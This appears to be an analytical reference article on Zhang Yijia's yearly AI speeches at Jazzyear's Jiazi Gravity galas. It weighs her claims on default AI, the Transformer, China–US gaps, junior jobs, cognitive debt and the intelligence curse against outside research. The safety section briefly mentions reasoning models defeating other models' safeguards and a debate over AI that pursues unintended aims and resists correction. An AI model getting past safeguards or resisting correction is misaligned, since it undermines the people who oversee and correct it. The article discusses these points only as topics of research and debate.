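# Zhang Yijia's speeches on AGI at Jazzyear's Jiazi Gravity conferences, 2023–2026

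## Zhang Yijia, Jazzyear and the speeches of 2023 and 2024

Zhang Yijia (张一甲) is the founder and chief executive of Jazzyear (甲子光年), a Chinese technology media company with its own think tank. Jazzyear runs a conference series called Jiazi Gravity (甲子引力). Its main event is a gala near the end of the year, which Zhang opens with a report on the state of artificial intelligence. In late 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and Chinese firms rushed to build large models (大模型, the usual Chinese term for such systems). The following years also brought a series of public predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Zhang's speeches since then are a yearly record of how one well-placed observer in Beijing's technology press presented these developments to an industry audience, though the record of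 the early speeches is sparse.

Jazzyear turned nine on 10 October 2026, so it was founded in 2017. Every year on that date, "Miss Jia" (甲小姐) publishes an anniversary essay and sets the theme of the coming gala, as she explains in *AI刚刚进入“第二序章”，远未到下半场* (2026), on 网易 (NetEase, a Chinese web portal). Miss Jia is almost certainly Zhang herself, since *jia* is the last character of her name. In the essay she recalls writing, over the Spring Festival holiday of 2019, about science becoming harder to advance. The average age at which Nobel laureates did their winning work was 37 in the prize's early days and later rose to 47. Her interest in how knowledge grows, and in what slows it down, therefore predates ChatGPT.

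The think tank's own publications are drier. One example is *中国AI行业系列观察报告*, a June 2025 survey of the Chinese and foreign AI industry by Liu Yao and Nurmemet Mahmut (2025), with Song Tao as head of the think tank. In their preface, Liu and Mahmut complain that exaggerated publicity and unrealistic forecasts are everywhere, and they offer a calmer third-party view without promising complete objectivity. The rest of the report mostly summarizes product launches (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others) and interviews with well-known figures.

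The digest is much more critical of the companies on some pages than on others. Liu and Mahmut's account of Baidu's driverless taxis reads like a press release, saying that the service represents the highest level of Chinese AI and that a vehicle costs less than a seventh as much as one from its American rival Waymo. Elsewhere they warn that Microsoft and Google back "open" technical standards largely to extend their own platforms.

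Liu Yao and Mahmut mostly report other people's views on AGI and its dangers, nearly all from people based in North America or Britain. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts AGI five to ten years away. Elon Musk expects superintelligence in 2025 or 2026, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of annihilation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. On China's position, they quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who considers Chinese technology already self-sufficient in many respects. Huang had a strong incentive to say this because Nvidia was losing Chinese sales to American export limits at the time. Liu Yao and Mahmut present these forecasts side by side without trying to reconcile them.

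### How Jazzyear makes the speech

The same people work on the gala. The last slide of Zhang's *2025人工智能产业30条判断* (2025) ("Thirty Judgments on the AI Industry in 2025") lists Zhang, Song Tao and Nurmemet Mahmut as the research team. A separate team of three made the video. Zhang delivers the speech, but it is also a think-tank product, so it makes sense to treat its claims as Jazzyear's house view.

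Zhang calls each numbered claim a "judgment" (判断). A typical slide has a judgment as its headline and two or three panels of evidence below it. Much of the evidence comes from outside Jazzyear. The source notes list the research group Epoch AI, the OECD, the consultancy Gartner, Barclays and various universities. Jazzyear selects the evidence and writes the headline. A reader who doubts a judgment can often check the chart below it to see whether the original measurement supports so broad a claim.

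The company panels are harder to check. By a count of the 2025 slides, ten of the thirty judgments come with a panel on a single named company and its product or programme. These companies include Infinigence (无问芯穹), which builds computing infrastructure for AI agents, and Kingdee (金蝶), a large maker of business software. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions.

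Nothing in the slides indicates that these companies paid for their place. No panel carries an advertising label, and the closing credits name no sponsor or partner. Whether any of the ten had a commercial tie to Jazzyear or to the gala is unknown. The slides also give no rule for choosing the examples. This matters nearly as much, because a company that illustrates a trend on stage gains from the exposure whether or not it paid.

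One of the judgments concerns the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all large models. Its example is RockAI (岩芯数智), a Chinese firm with an alternative design called Yan. Zhang writes in the headline that the search for alternatives continues but has not yet shaken the Transformer's position. Jazzyear's assessment is thus kept separate from RockAI's ambition, whereas a promotional slide would have announced the Transformer's decline.

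The twenty-fourth judgment describes a "new paradigm" for AI cloud services, in which agents drive a full stack of data, computing power, models and applications. The panel on the company 北电数智 repeats that description word for word. Jazzyear either took the trend from the company's account of itself or described the company in terms of the trend. Either way, the example is not independent evidence for the claim.

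The 2025 slides are the only ones that allow this kind of inspection, and earlier galas may have followed another format.

### The record of 2023 and 2024

No text of Zhang's opening speech for 2023 or 2024 has been found, so it is unknown what she said about the arrival of AGI, the gap between China and the United States in AI, or the risks of the technology.

In December 2025, Zhang called 2023 the year of "surprise" and 2024 the year of "commercial interrogation", and used "default AI" as her term for 2025. The labels for 2023 and 2024 are retrospective, and she may have described those years quite differently at the time.

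A survey Jazzyear published between the two speeches gives a partial check. In early 2024, just before the Spring Festival, Jazzyear's reporters Liu, Suhoi and Zhao asked more than 30 AI practitioners, from makers of large models to academic researchers, for a keyword for 2023, the year's "Magic Moment", a time when they had felt lost, a prediction for 2024, and a message to themselves a year earlier or later. Zhang was not among the reporters, so the survey is evidence about the mood around her and about what her company chose to ask.

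Some Chinese researchers and founders were surprised by large models. Li Zhifei, who runs the voice-technology company Mobvoi, described talking to his firm's new model until two in the morning in April 2023. It seemed capable of a kind of logical deduction that nobody had deliberately trained into it, and he suspected he would never fully understand it. Zhang Jiajun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had worked on large models since 2020 but had not expected such rapid progress. Huang Dongxu, co-founder of the database company PingCap, gave a photo of his kitchen to GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, and got a dinner suggestion with a recipe.

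Respondents had to name a magic moment and a time of confusion, which made them more likely to express astonishment than if they had been asked to describe their year. Even so, some of the answers were businesslike. A co-founder of the start-up EasyLink said the year's magic moment was a contract with a city commercial bank, for which the team built and launched a product in little more than a month. Wang Shijin of the speech-technology company iFLYTEK used part of his answer to report 178,000 new large-model developers on its platform.

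Some people in the industry already had commercial doubts before 2024. Li Bojie, co-founder of the start-up LogenicAI, spent the first half of 2023 building demonstrations of search tools, games and digital companions. After looking at what OpenAI charged for its models, he concluded that cost was the main obstacle to selling to consumers and that unreliable answers were the main obstacle to selling to businesses, and he moved into infrastructure. Guo Rentong of the database company Zilliz predicted that weak reasoning and planning would limit the uses of large models in 2024, and that investors around the world might lose enthusiasm.

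Li Zhifei came closest to Zhang's later scheme. He divided the large-model era into two halves. In the first, hundreds of models competed and everyone was busy and panicked. In the second, each company would have to say what it was for, what protected it from rivals and how it would earn money. These halves closely match what Zhang called "surprise" and "commercial interrogation" almost two years later. The match suggests that her labels describe reasonably well where attention was moving, though they are less convincing as boundaries between years. The later boundary is the weaker one, because in June 2025 Liu Yao and Mahmut still described consumer business models as unsettled and wrote that companies had to prove a clear return on AI spending.

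Liu and colleagues also collected views on the gap with the United States. Zeng Guoyang, technology chief of the Chinese model company ModelBest (面壁智能, called "Wall Intelligence" in the English text), recalled that at a meeting in late 2022 his team judged itself at least a year behind ChatGPT and could not work out how OpenAI had trained it. In February 2023 he paid out of his own pocket to have 260 sample dialogues labeled. A model trained on those alone began to behave somewhat like ChatGPT, and the problem suddenly looked like a matter of getting more and better data.

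Wang said that by October iFLYTEK's latest model had overtaken ChatGPT in Chinese and was comparable in English on 48 tasks. This was a company's claim about its own product, and the standard for comparison was now GPT-4, which had been out for seven months. Zhang Jiajun, who had less commercial interest in the comparison, said Chinese models were still catching up with GPT-4. Li Bojie expected freely downloadable models from anywhere in the world to reach that level during 2024. By these accounts, Chinese models were closing the gap with the ChatGPT of 2022 but still trailed the best American system of the day.

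These practitioners' worries were mostly about whether the technology would work. Chen Hongyang of the research institute Zhejiang Lab had feared that developers would chase general ability, neglect practical uses and all end up with much the same model. Huang asked whether anyone could stop models from inventing answers, even if quality suffered somewhat, reasoning that an ordinary person who never talks nonsense may be more useful than a genius who sometimes does. A year later, Guo asked himself which of his abilities AI would eliminate and which it would strengthen.

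The boldest statement on AGI came from Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, who predicted that 2024 would be "the first year of AGI". The phrase probably translates *yuannian* (元年), which the Chinese business press often uses for the opening year of an era, and it need not mean that AGI ithas arrived. Liu Yao and Mahmut noted the same word applied to agents in 2024 and 2025. If Zhang Peng meant that AGI would arrive in 2024, the prediction failed, at least by Jazzyear's later standard. In December 2025 Zhang Yijia still described AGI as a future goal, and she thought reaching it would first require models that could handle text, images and sound within a single system.

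## The December 2025 speech: AI that is switched on by default

Zhang opened the gala on 3 December 2025 with a five-part report: a review of the year, a theme, a definition, thirty judgments, and a closing reflection on the "intelligence curse", the idea that AGI could remove the incentive to invest in people. Her theme was 轰然成势，万象归一, roughly "a force gathers with a roar, and all things return to one". Zhang explains the first half as energy at a critical point and the second as order becoming aware of itself. She seems to have meant that AI had built up enough momentum to change its surroundings, and that a scattered field was converging. The theme is loose enough to fit almost any recent year in AI. Her definition is more useful because a reader can compare it with how people use AI.

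### Default AI

Zhang defines default AI (默认式AI) as AI that is present and switched on without the user having to choose or notice it. She labels its three features in English as non-optional, invisible and system-integrated. Software that sharpens a phone's photographs before the owner sees them has all three. Such software is older than ChatGPT, so the change must be that general-purpose models are starting to be built in the same way. In three accompanying slogans, she describes switching AI off, not using it and not knowing how to use it as becoming the exception.

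Zhang describes default AI as the last of three stages. With tool AI, a person thinks "I'm using AI"; with assistive AI, "AI is helping me"; and with default AI, "AI is just there". She uses the same stages again in her judgments on operating systems and cloud computing.

Her evidence is thinner. It consists of two percentages from an April 2025 survey of 5,031 American adults by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and the polling company Morning Consult. *2025: The State of Consumer AI* (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61 per cent had used AI in the previous six months. Menlo's press release, published in the National Law Review as *Menlo Ventures' 2025 Consumer AI Report* (2025), reports that 19 per cent used it daily.

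Neither figure measures default AI, because respondents reported their own use and could not report AI they had not noticed. The figures also fit poorly with the slogans, since 39 per cent of adults had apparently not used AI at all in six months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, in which 57 per cent of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. About 35 per cent of households used it to find information, but only 14 per cent of people trusted that information. Default AI therefore looks more like a forecast about product design than a description of 2025, and if the forecast is right, AI will reach many people who do not trust it.

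### The thirty judgments and the road to AGI

The judgments cover technology (1 to 11), products (12 to 21), industry (22 to 26) and society (27 to 30). The product group applies default AI most directly. Zhang expects AI to take over the role of an operating system, agents to deal with each other through software with no visible interface, and agents working in the background to replace the chat window. She also argues that a company's data now limits its use of AI more than its choice of model does. One slide, sourced to the accounting firm KPMG, shows the share of companies using agents rising from 11 to 42 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2025. In the industry group, she describes OpenAI turning towards consumers and Anthropic towards businesses, software firms starting to charge for results instead of seats, and robots approaching wide use but lacking good training data.

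The term AGI appears only twice in the deck, in the headline of the tenth judgment and in the definition of the intelligence curse. Zhang gives no date for AGI, but she makes claims about which parts of the technology are improving and which are missing.

She starts with the "baseline of intelligence" (智能基线), the general level of ability that every application depends on. In the first judgment she calls its rise the essential driving force of AI, and she writes that AI is getting stronger in nine dimensions. These come from an OECD list and include language, problem solving, creativity, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Next to the list is a chart of language models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the models of November 2025. The chart is reasonable evidence for language and problem solving but not for manipulation, because language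 models don't physically handle objects. Zhang is more careful about robots in the eleventh judgment, where she writes that robot models do not yet have a common architecture equivalent to the Transformer.

The second judgment, that the Transformer's position is unshaken, is about how much computation long texts require. A Transformer compares each piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Many rival designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, carry forward a compressed memory instead, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. Zhang lists nine alternatives as well as hybrids.

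Several heads of Chinese laboratories took up the same subject on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Tsinghua University held with the model developer Zhipu. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, recalls that the company's chip designers asked him in 2021 whether models would still be Transformers in three years. He could not tell them, but models were still Transformers in 2026. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, however, described a design that makes the comparisons with less computation, beat the full version on long tasks and ran six to ten times as fast. Zhang's judgment therefore held, although engineers were replacing the part of the Transformer that requires the most computation.

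Zhang's fourth judgment, the most theoretical, is that agents and world models have the same origin, and that a world model appears once an agent is strong enough. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what its actions will lead to. She takes this judgment from research at Google DeepMind. To reliably reach goals many steps away, an agent has to choose its actions according to where they are likely to lead, so an observer who sees enough of its choices can work out those likelihoods. Her slide gives an example with two states, in which the environment's true probabilities are 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent's are 0.29, 0.72, 0.38 and 0.61. A chart on the same slide shows the average error shrinking as the agent learns to pursue longer goals.

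This reasoning covers only the environment in which the agent acts. An agent that is excellent at booking flights would contain a model of booking sites, which is far from a model of the physical world. The headline omits this limit, which matters a good deal for AGI. As Lin pointed out at AGI-Next, agents were still working mostly inside computers, while much scientific work needs physical experiments to show whether an idea is right.

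In the sixth judgment, Zhang says that the "second half" (下半场) of AI has begun. In the first half, progress came from better models and training methods, and her examples include the image-recognition network AlexNet, the Transformer and GPT-3. Then a general recipe emerged based on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results. If one recipe works for most tests, the harder job is deciding what is worth testing. Zhang concludes that the advantage shifts from those who train better to those who define better.

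At the January summit, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, asked what task would convince anyone that a laboratory's new model could teach itself. He wondered about running a trading system that made a lot of money, or solving a scientific problem that people could not. But he also said that models for business were still improving steadily through larger initial training runs and diligent further training on real tasks, with no sign of slowing. On his account, better training was still producing gains, so "second half" overstates the break.

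In the tenth judgment, Zhang writes that "native" multimodality is the necessary road to AGI. In older, spliced models, a separate component turns images or sound into a form that a language model can use, and a connector joins that component to the language model. A native model does this within one system. The slide lists eight releases between June and November 2025 as proof that the native design has become standard.

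The eight product releases on the list show that developers were moving in this direction, but they cannot show that AGI is impossible by any other route. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, agreed with Zhang about the goal and compared it to the way the human brain integrates the senses. He was less sure that the industry had reached it, because most laboratories were still concentrating on text, and multimodal models, including Zhipu's own, had drawn little attention. Lin added that teaching a model to see had often made it worse at other things, and that his team had only just stopped this from happening. Tang also named memory, continuous learning and self-awareness as things that people have and models lack, which suggests that multimodality, even if necessary, is not enough for AGI. Zhang does cover memory in her fifth judgment, but mainly as a trade-off between accuracy, speed and cost.

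### What the speech implies about China

None of the thirty headlines mentions China or the United States, but Zhang's choice of evidence conveys her view of China's position. The capability chart shows models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax competing with those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two of the eight multimodal releases are Google's, and at least four (Step 3, GLM-4.5V, Qwen3-Omni and Emu3.5) are Chinese.

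China is most prominent in the seventh judgment, on cost. Zhang argues that developers are moving from increasing scale to reducing waste, and that the cost of each unit of intelligence is the new measure of success. She credits DeepSeek with breaking the industry's dependence on ever more expensive training. The slide's other examples include Zhipu's GLM-4.6, listed with a saving of more than 30 per cent in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and a coding service at one seventh of Claude's price.

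A low price is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company can sell below cost to win customers and a cheaper model may need more supervision. Yao gave the example of a worker with ten tasks a day. A strong model completes eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six, but the worker doesn't know in advance which will fail, and checking takes time. He said this is why many Americans pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. Tang's view was closer to Zhang's. He proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment, a term close to hers.

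Much of this thrift comes from necessity. Wang Yu, the Tsinghua engineer who started the infrastructure company Infinigence, spoke at the same gala about limited computing power, and his company tries to save at every stage. Tsinghua University (2026) describes an aim of cutting AI costs by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 through improvements that run from energy conversion to the finished service. Zhang comes closest to discussing the shortage in her eighth judgment, where she expects alternatives to GPUs, the standard chips for AI, to take half of the market by 2029. She presents this as a change in technology and does not mention export limits in the headline.

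The laboratory leaders were blunter in January. Tang said that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening, even if some people might think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, because most American models were closed and Chinese successes came largely in open-source releases. His objection only partly applies to Zhang's chart, which includes closed American models. But the chart cannot include unreleased models, so it may still make the gap look smaller than it is.

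Lin estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. American laboratories could spend a large share of theirs on the next generation of research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. Yao thought the chance was fairly high, since Chinese teams quickly reproduce and often improve on whatever others have shown to be possible. He named two structural obstacles: the machines needed to make advanced chips and China's immature market for business software. But he thought the shortage of people willing to bet on unproven ideas mattered more.

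In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that computing power explained all the visible differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications, according to minutes described in Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. If they are accurate, they complicate Zhang's use of DeepSeek, because the company that made cheap training famous believed it most lacked money and chips.

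Fortune (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two pictures. It argues that Chinese companies have less capital, fewer advanced chips and smaller profits at home, so they compete through open models, low costs and quick application, and aim to industrialize AI rather than build the best model. Default AI suits that strategy well, because a country can put AI into everything without having the strongest model. It fits less well with Zhang's first judgment, that raw ability still drives everything else.

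### One judgment put to the test: AI and software

Zhang's eighteenth judgment is that AI is writing code but cannot yet build software. She presumably means that AI can produce working passages of code on request but cannot take charge of a whole program, which includes fitting each change into the existing code and keeping the program running. The judgment is a good one to check because it makes a definite claim and new evidence on it soon appeared.

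Most of her figures match *2025 State of AI Code Quality* (2025) by Qodo, which sells AI tools for reviewing code. Qodo's announcement, *Despite 78% Claiming Productivity Gains, Two in Three Developers Say AI Misses Critical Context* (2025), reports that the company surveyed more than 600 developers and that 82 per cent used AI assistants daily or weekly. Four of the numbers on Zhang's slide group these developers by how often AI invents things and how much they trust it. According to EMARKETER's *AI boosts code speed and quality, yet doubts persist*, 76.4 per cent saw frequent inventions and would not release the code without a review, 11.8 per cent saw few but still had little confidence, and 3.8 per cent saw few and trusted the output. The remaining 8.0 per cent on the slide would be people who trusted AI despite frequent errors.

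These answers are about trust, which is a poor proxy for whether AI can build a program, because careful teams review their colleagues' code too. Qodo also had a commercial reason to stress the problem, since its report recommends continuous review.

The claim was already in doubt by January. Tang told the AGI-Next audience that GLM-4.5, released the previous July, had produced many bugs when users asked it to make a version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. Zhipu then trained its models in many programming environments, where they could learn from whether their code worked. Tang presented a playable game, including its interface and underlying logic, that had been generated from a single sentence. The moderator, Li Guangmi, said that agents could now do one to two days of human work in three to five hours.

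Yao went further, saying in ChinaTalk's translation that Anthropic's Claude had already written 95 per cent of the code for the Claude project, and that people in the coding industry now talked to their computers in plain English instead of writing code. He admitted that the second claim was a slight exaggeration. Still, a playable game is software, so the claim "cannot yet build software" was too sweeping within weeks of the speech.

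A narrower version of the judgment held up better. Lin told the same audience that developers had moved from competition problems, where a model only has to produce an answer, to software engineering, where it has to open folders, look at file names and work through many steps. He called maintaining a project pretty hard. SWE-bench, one of the two tests his team watched most closely, measures whether a model can submit a change that resolves a reported problem in a program. In July 2025 the team had been pleased with scores of 67 and 69, and by January some models were above 75. These scores show that AI was getting closer to what Zhang meant by building software, but not that it could already do so, because resolving one problem at a time is a smaller job than taking charge of a whole program.

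Qodo (2026) commissioned a survey of 500 American engineers, developers and engineering managers at large organizations in March 2026 and found that confidence in AI's output was high. The full report, *The AI Coding Paradox* (2026), also found that 89 per cent of organizations had had at least one AI-related incident in a live system, and that 25 per cent had suffered an outage because of AI-generated code. The survey gives no comparable rate for code that people wrote, so it cannot show that AI made incidents or outages more common. It does suggest that the lack of confidence on Zhang's slide had faded while errors continued.

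She also claims on her slide that a veteran with AI creates more value than a novice with AI. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses for Google's annual study of software development and found that AI helps strong teams improve and worsens the problems of struggling ones. Because they studied teams, their finding only indirectly supports a claim about individuals.

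## The December 2025 speech on jobs, safety and the place of people

In the twenty-seventh judgment, the first of four on society, Zhang generalizes her remark about veterans and novices in programming. She writes in the headline that AI is reshaping the workforce and that junior employees face a job crisis. The other three judgments concern management, safety and the human mind, and lead into her closing reflection on the intelligence curse. This is the gloomiest part of the speech, and the quality of its evidence varies widely.

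### Junior employees

Most of the numbers on the jobs slide come from Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?*, in which Henley Wing Chiu analyzed nearly 180 million job postings worldwide. He took the postings from company websites, trained a classifier to sort them into 650 job titles, and compared January to October 2025 with the same months of 2024. Postings fell 8 per cent overall. Those for directors, vice-presidents and top executives fell 1.7 per cent, those for managers 5.7 per cent, and those for "individual contributors", who manage nobody, 9 per cent. Zhang adds that companies want more people to take part in decisions and fewer to carry them out, which is close to Chiu's explanation.

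These figures support her claim about senior posts but provide little evidence about beginners, because Chiu's analysis has no entry-level category. His "individual contributor" category includes both recent graduates and programmers with twenty years' experience, and postings in it fell only one percentage point more than the market.

Zhang also shows the ten job titles with the steepest declines, under a heading about creative work. Three of the ten are creative occupations: computer graphic artists, photographers and writers. But at least three others are in corporate compliance and environmental work, and Chiu attributed their declines to American politics and saw no role for AI. Even senior compliance jobs were affected, with postings for chief compliance officers falling 37 per cent. Chiu also found that software engineering had held up well and that customer service postings had fallen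 only 4 per cent, although many people had expected AI to hit both.

Another chart on the slide runs from 2015 to 2025 and marks the release of ChatGPT as the turning point. It probably comes from Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), which is much better evidence for Zhang's headline. They used online résumés to follow about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI once it advertised for someone to build the technology into its work.

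Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The adopters mostly hired fewer juniors and did not dismiss more of them. They made up 3.7 per cent of firms in the data but about 16 per cent of employment.

It is a little odd that the decline began so early, since few firms could have automated much within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they could not test this with their data. If they are right and the managers expected too much of AI, some of the jobs may come back.

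Research in 2026 has not settled the question. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. By June 2026, their employment in the highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. However, the gap for young workers shrank when the researchers accounted for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers do not regard their results as proof that AI was the cause.

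Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found less sign of an effect in job advertisements. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), they reported that vacancies in occupations highly exposed to AI began to fall behind before ChatGPT's release, and that junior and senior vacancies in those occupations moved broadly in parallel. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026. They found none, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees.

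The unemployment and payroll results can be reconciled, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. The vacancy data are harder to reconcile. On balance, Zhang's claim that juniors are more vulnerable than seniors has reasonable support, but "crisis" is too strong, and it is still uncertain how much of the change is due to AI.

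All of this evidence is American or global, although Zhang was addressing a Chinese audience. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) has a chapter on the Chinese mainland, where postings for AI jobs boomed in 2021 and 2022 and fell sharply in 2023. Those postings measure demand for AI specialists, which is a poor guide to an ordinary beginner's prospects. PwC also found that junior roles highly exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed ones to require traditionally senior skills such as leadership. Some junior jobs may therefore be getting harder to enter without disappearing.

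### Agents and management

In her more cheerful twenty-eighth judgment, Zhang writes that the ultimate potential of agents in business is to improve the "management science" of a whole organization by freeing it from the uncertainty of managing people. She connects agents with standard operating procedures, objectives and key results, and the plan-do-check-act cycle. Staff may forget a written procedure, skip a step or interpret it in their own way. An agent would presumably carry out each step and leave a record.

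Zhang offers a conceptual argument here, along with a panel on Kingdee and its "seven transformations" for businesses, but no measurement of whether agents improve management. Agents also make mistakes, so a company that replaces staff with them may exchange one kind of uncertainty for another. Zhang's treatment of human unpredictability as a problem that AI can remove also fits awkwardly with the end of the speech, a few slides later, where she worries about a world that no longer needs people.

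### Cognitive debt

In the thirtieth judgment, Zhang claims that AI leads to "cognitive debt" and makes people "stupid" (笨, in her quotation marks). The main evidence is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in June 2025. They recruited 54 people from universities around Boston and split them into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third without tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

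After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group (83.3 per cent) could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, against 2 of 18 (11.1 per cent) in each of the other groups. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even in such a small sample. It is also unsurprising, because people remember sentences they have composed better than ones they have copied.

Zhang also reports a 55 per cent fall in brain connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are related. The word "fall" is misleading because the figure compares people writing with ChatGPT to people writing unaided, and does not mean that anyone's brain had declined over time. A person using a calculator would probably show less brain activity than a person doing long division, but that would not mean the calculator had caused damage.

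A lasting effect would have to appear after people stopped using the tool. Kosmyna and colleagues tried to test this in a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity, but only 18 people took part. Milan Stankovic and colleagues later published a comment that raised concerns about the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Kosmyna's team had asked journalists not to describe the findings with words such as "stupid" or "dumb", so Zhang's headline goes further than the researchers were willing to.

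The rest of the slide is weaker. One panel shows a negative correlation between using AI and critical thinking, but people who think less critically may rely on AI more. Another is a warning about "digital dementia", the idea that heavy dependence on smart devices worsens attention disorders and memory. Such worries predate ChatGPT and are mostly about phones and screens. The evidence does support the narrower claim that people learn less from a task when they let AI do it.

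### Safety

The twenty-ninth judgment is that AI safety is moving from "patching" to "native design", and from protecting single points to governing the whole system. Zhang also puts this in English as a move from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI", though who coined the contrast is unclear. In the first approach, a company trains a model, then adds filters and corrects weaknesses as people find them. The second makes safety a requirement from the start, when the company chooses the training data, the training goals and what the system may do without permission.

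Most of Zhang's evidence is about how weak current protections are. She cites research showing that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can defeat other models' safeguards. She also cites survey figures, apparently from the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook for 2025. Of the organizations surveyed, 66 per cent expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than any other technology in the coming year, but only 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. That figure was 31 per cent among small organizations and 59 per cent among large ones.

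These are good reasons not to rely on patches alone, but they do not show that developers know how to build a safe general-purpose model from the beginning, or that the industry is moving that way. The contrast between patching and designing for safety is also too sharp, because AI developers will probably need to do both. Aircraft makers design for safety from the start and still have to issue corrections after an aircraft enters service.

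Zhang mainly discusses security here: attackers who get past a model's safeguards, and companies that install AI without checking it. Much of the wider debate about AI safety concerns loss of control, in which a capable system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction. Zhang comes closest to this in a panel on how dangerous behaviour by AI can set off a chain of further risks. None of her headlines or panel titles mentions AI that deceives its developers, the use of AI to make weapons, or human extinction. Her research team knew of the debate, because Mahmut had co-written the June 2025 survey that reported Musk's estimate of the chance of annihilation.

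### The intelligence curse

Zhang devotes the last part of the speech to the intelligence curse, a danger that could arise even if AI always obeyed its owners. As she defines it, the curse begins once AGI is widespread. The states, companies and laboratories that control AI no longer depend on human labour to obtain value, so they lose the economic incentive to invest in people through education, welfare and employment. Most people become economically marginal, and power in society becomes unbalanced.

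A drawing beside the definition shows a company as a pyramid with five layers, from entry-level employees to chief officers. AI replaces the layers one at a time from the bottom until only the chief officers remain. Another panel's heading says that AI's superiority to humans is already a fact, and the chart below it appears to show test scores from 2012 to 2024. Outscoring people on tests is a much weaker achievement than replacing them at work, as Zhang's own judgment on software implied.

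The idea and the pyramid both come from *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in April 2025. Drago and Laine argue that a company will stop hiring graduates if an AI system costs less than training them. As AI improves, the company will make the same calculation about experienced staff and eventually managers. In their account, workers lose their bargaining power, and more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI.

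Drago and Laine then apply the same reasoning to governments. Modern states pay for schools and hospitals partly because they need healthy, educated people to produce wealth, pay taxes and defend the country. If AI does that work, a government can draw its revenue from a few owners of AI, and spending on everyone else brings it little return. People also lose much of their power to object, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers. This can happen without malice, because a company that kept unneeded staff out of kindness would have higher costs than its competitors, and a state that did something similar might fear falling behind its rivals.

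The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and unaccountable governments. A ruler who can rely on oil revenue needs productive taxpayers less, and so has less reason to educate or listen to them. In the analogy, AGI takes the place of oil.

The bad outcome in this analogy is avoidable. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly from the revenue. The effect of new wealth therefore depends a lot on who holds political power when it arrives. Economists disagree about how much resources cause bad government, and a government that was already bad may spend the money badly.

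Drago and Laine therefore want technical defences against AI catastrophes, partly so that fear of catastrophe does not become a reason to concentrate control of AI. They also want to spread AI that makes ordinary people more capable, and *The Intelligence Curse* ends with a plan that includes making institutions more democratic as AI grows more powerful. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago recommends open-source AI and products that leave users in control of their data. He has a commercial interest in such products because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that promotes a privacy-preserving approach to AI.

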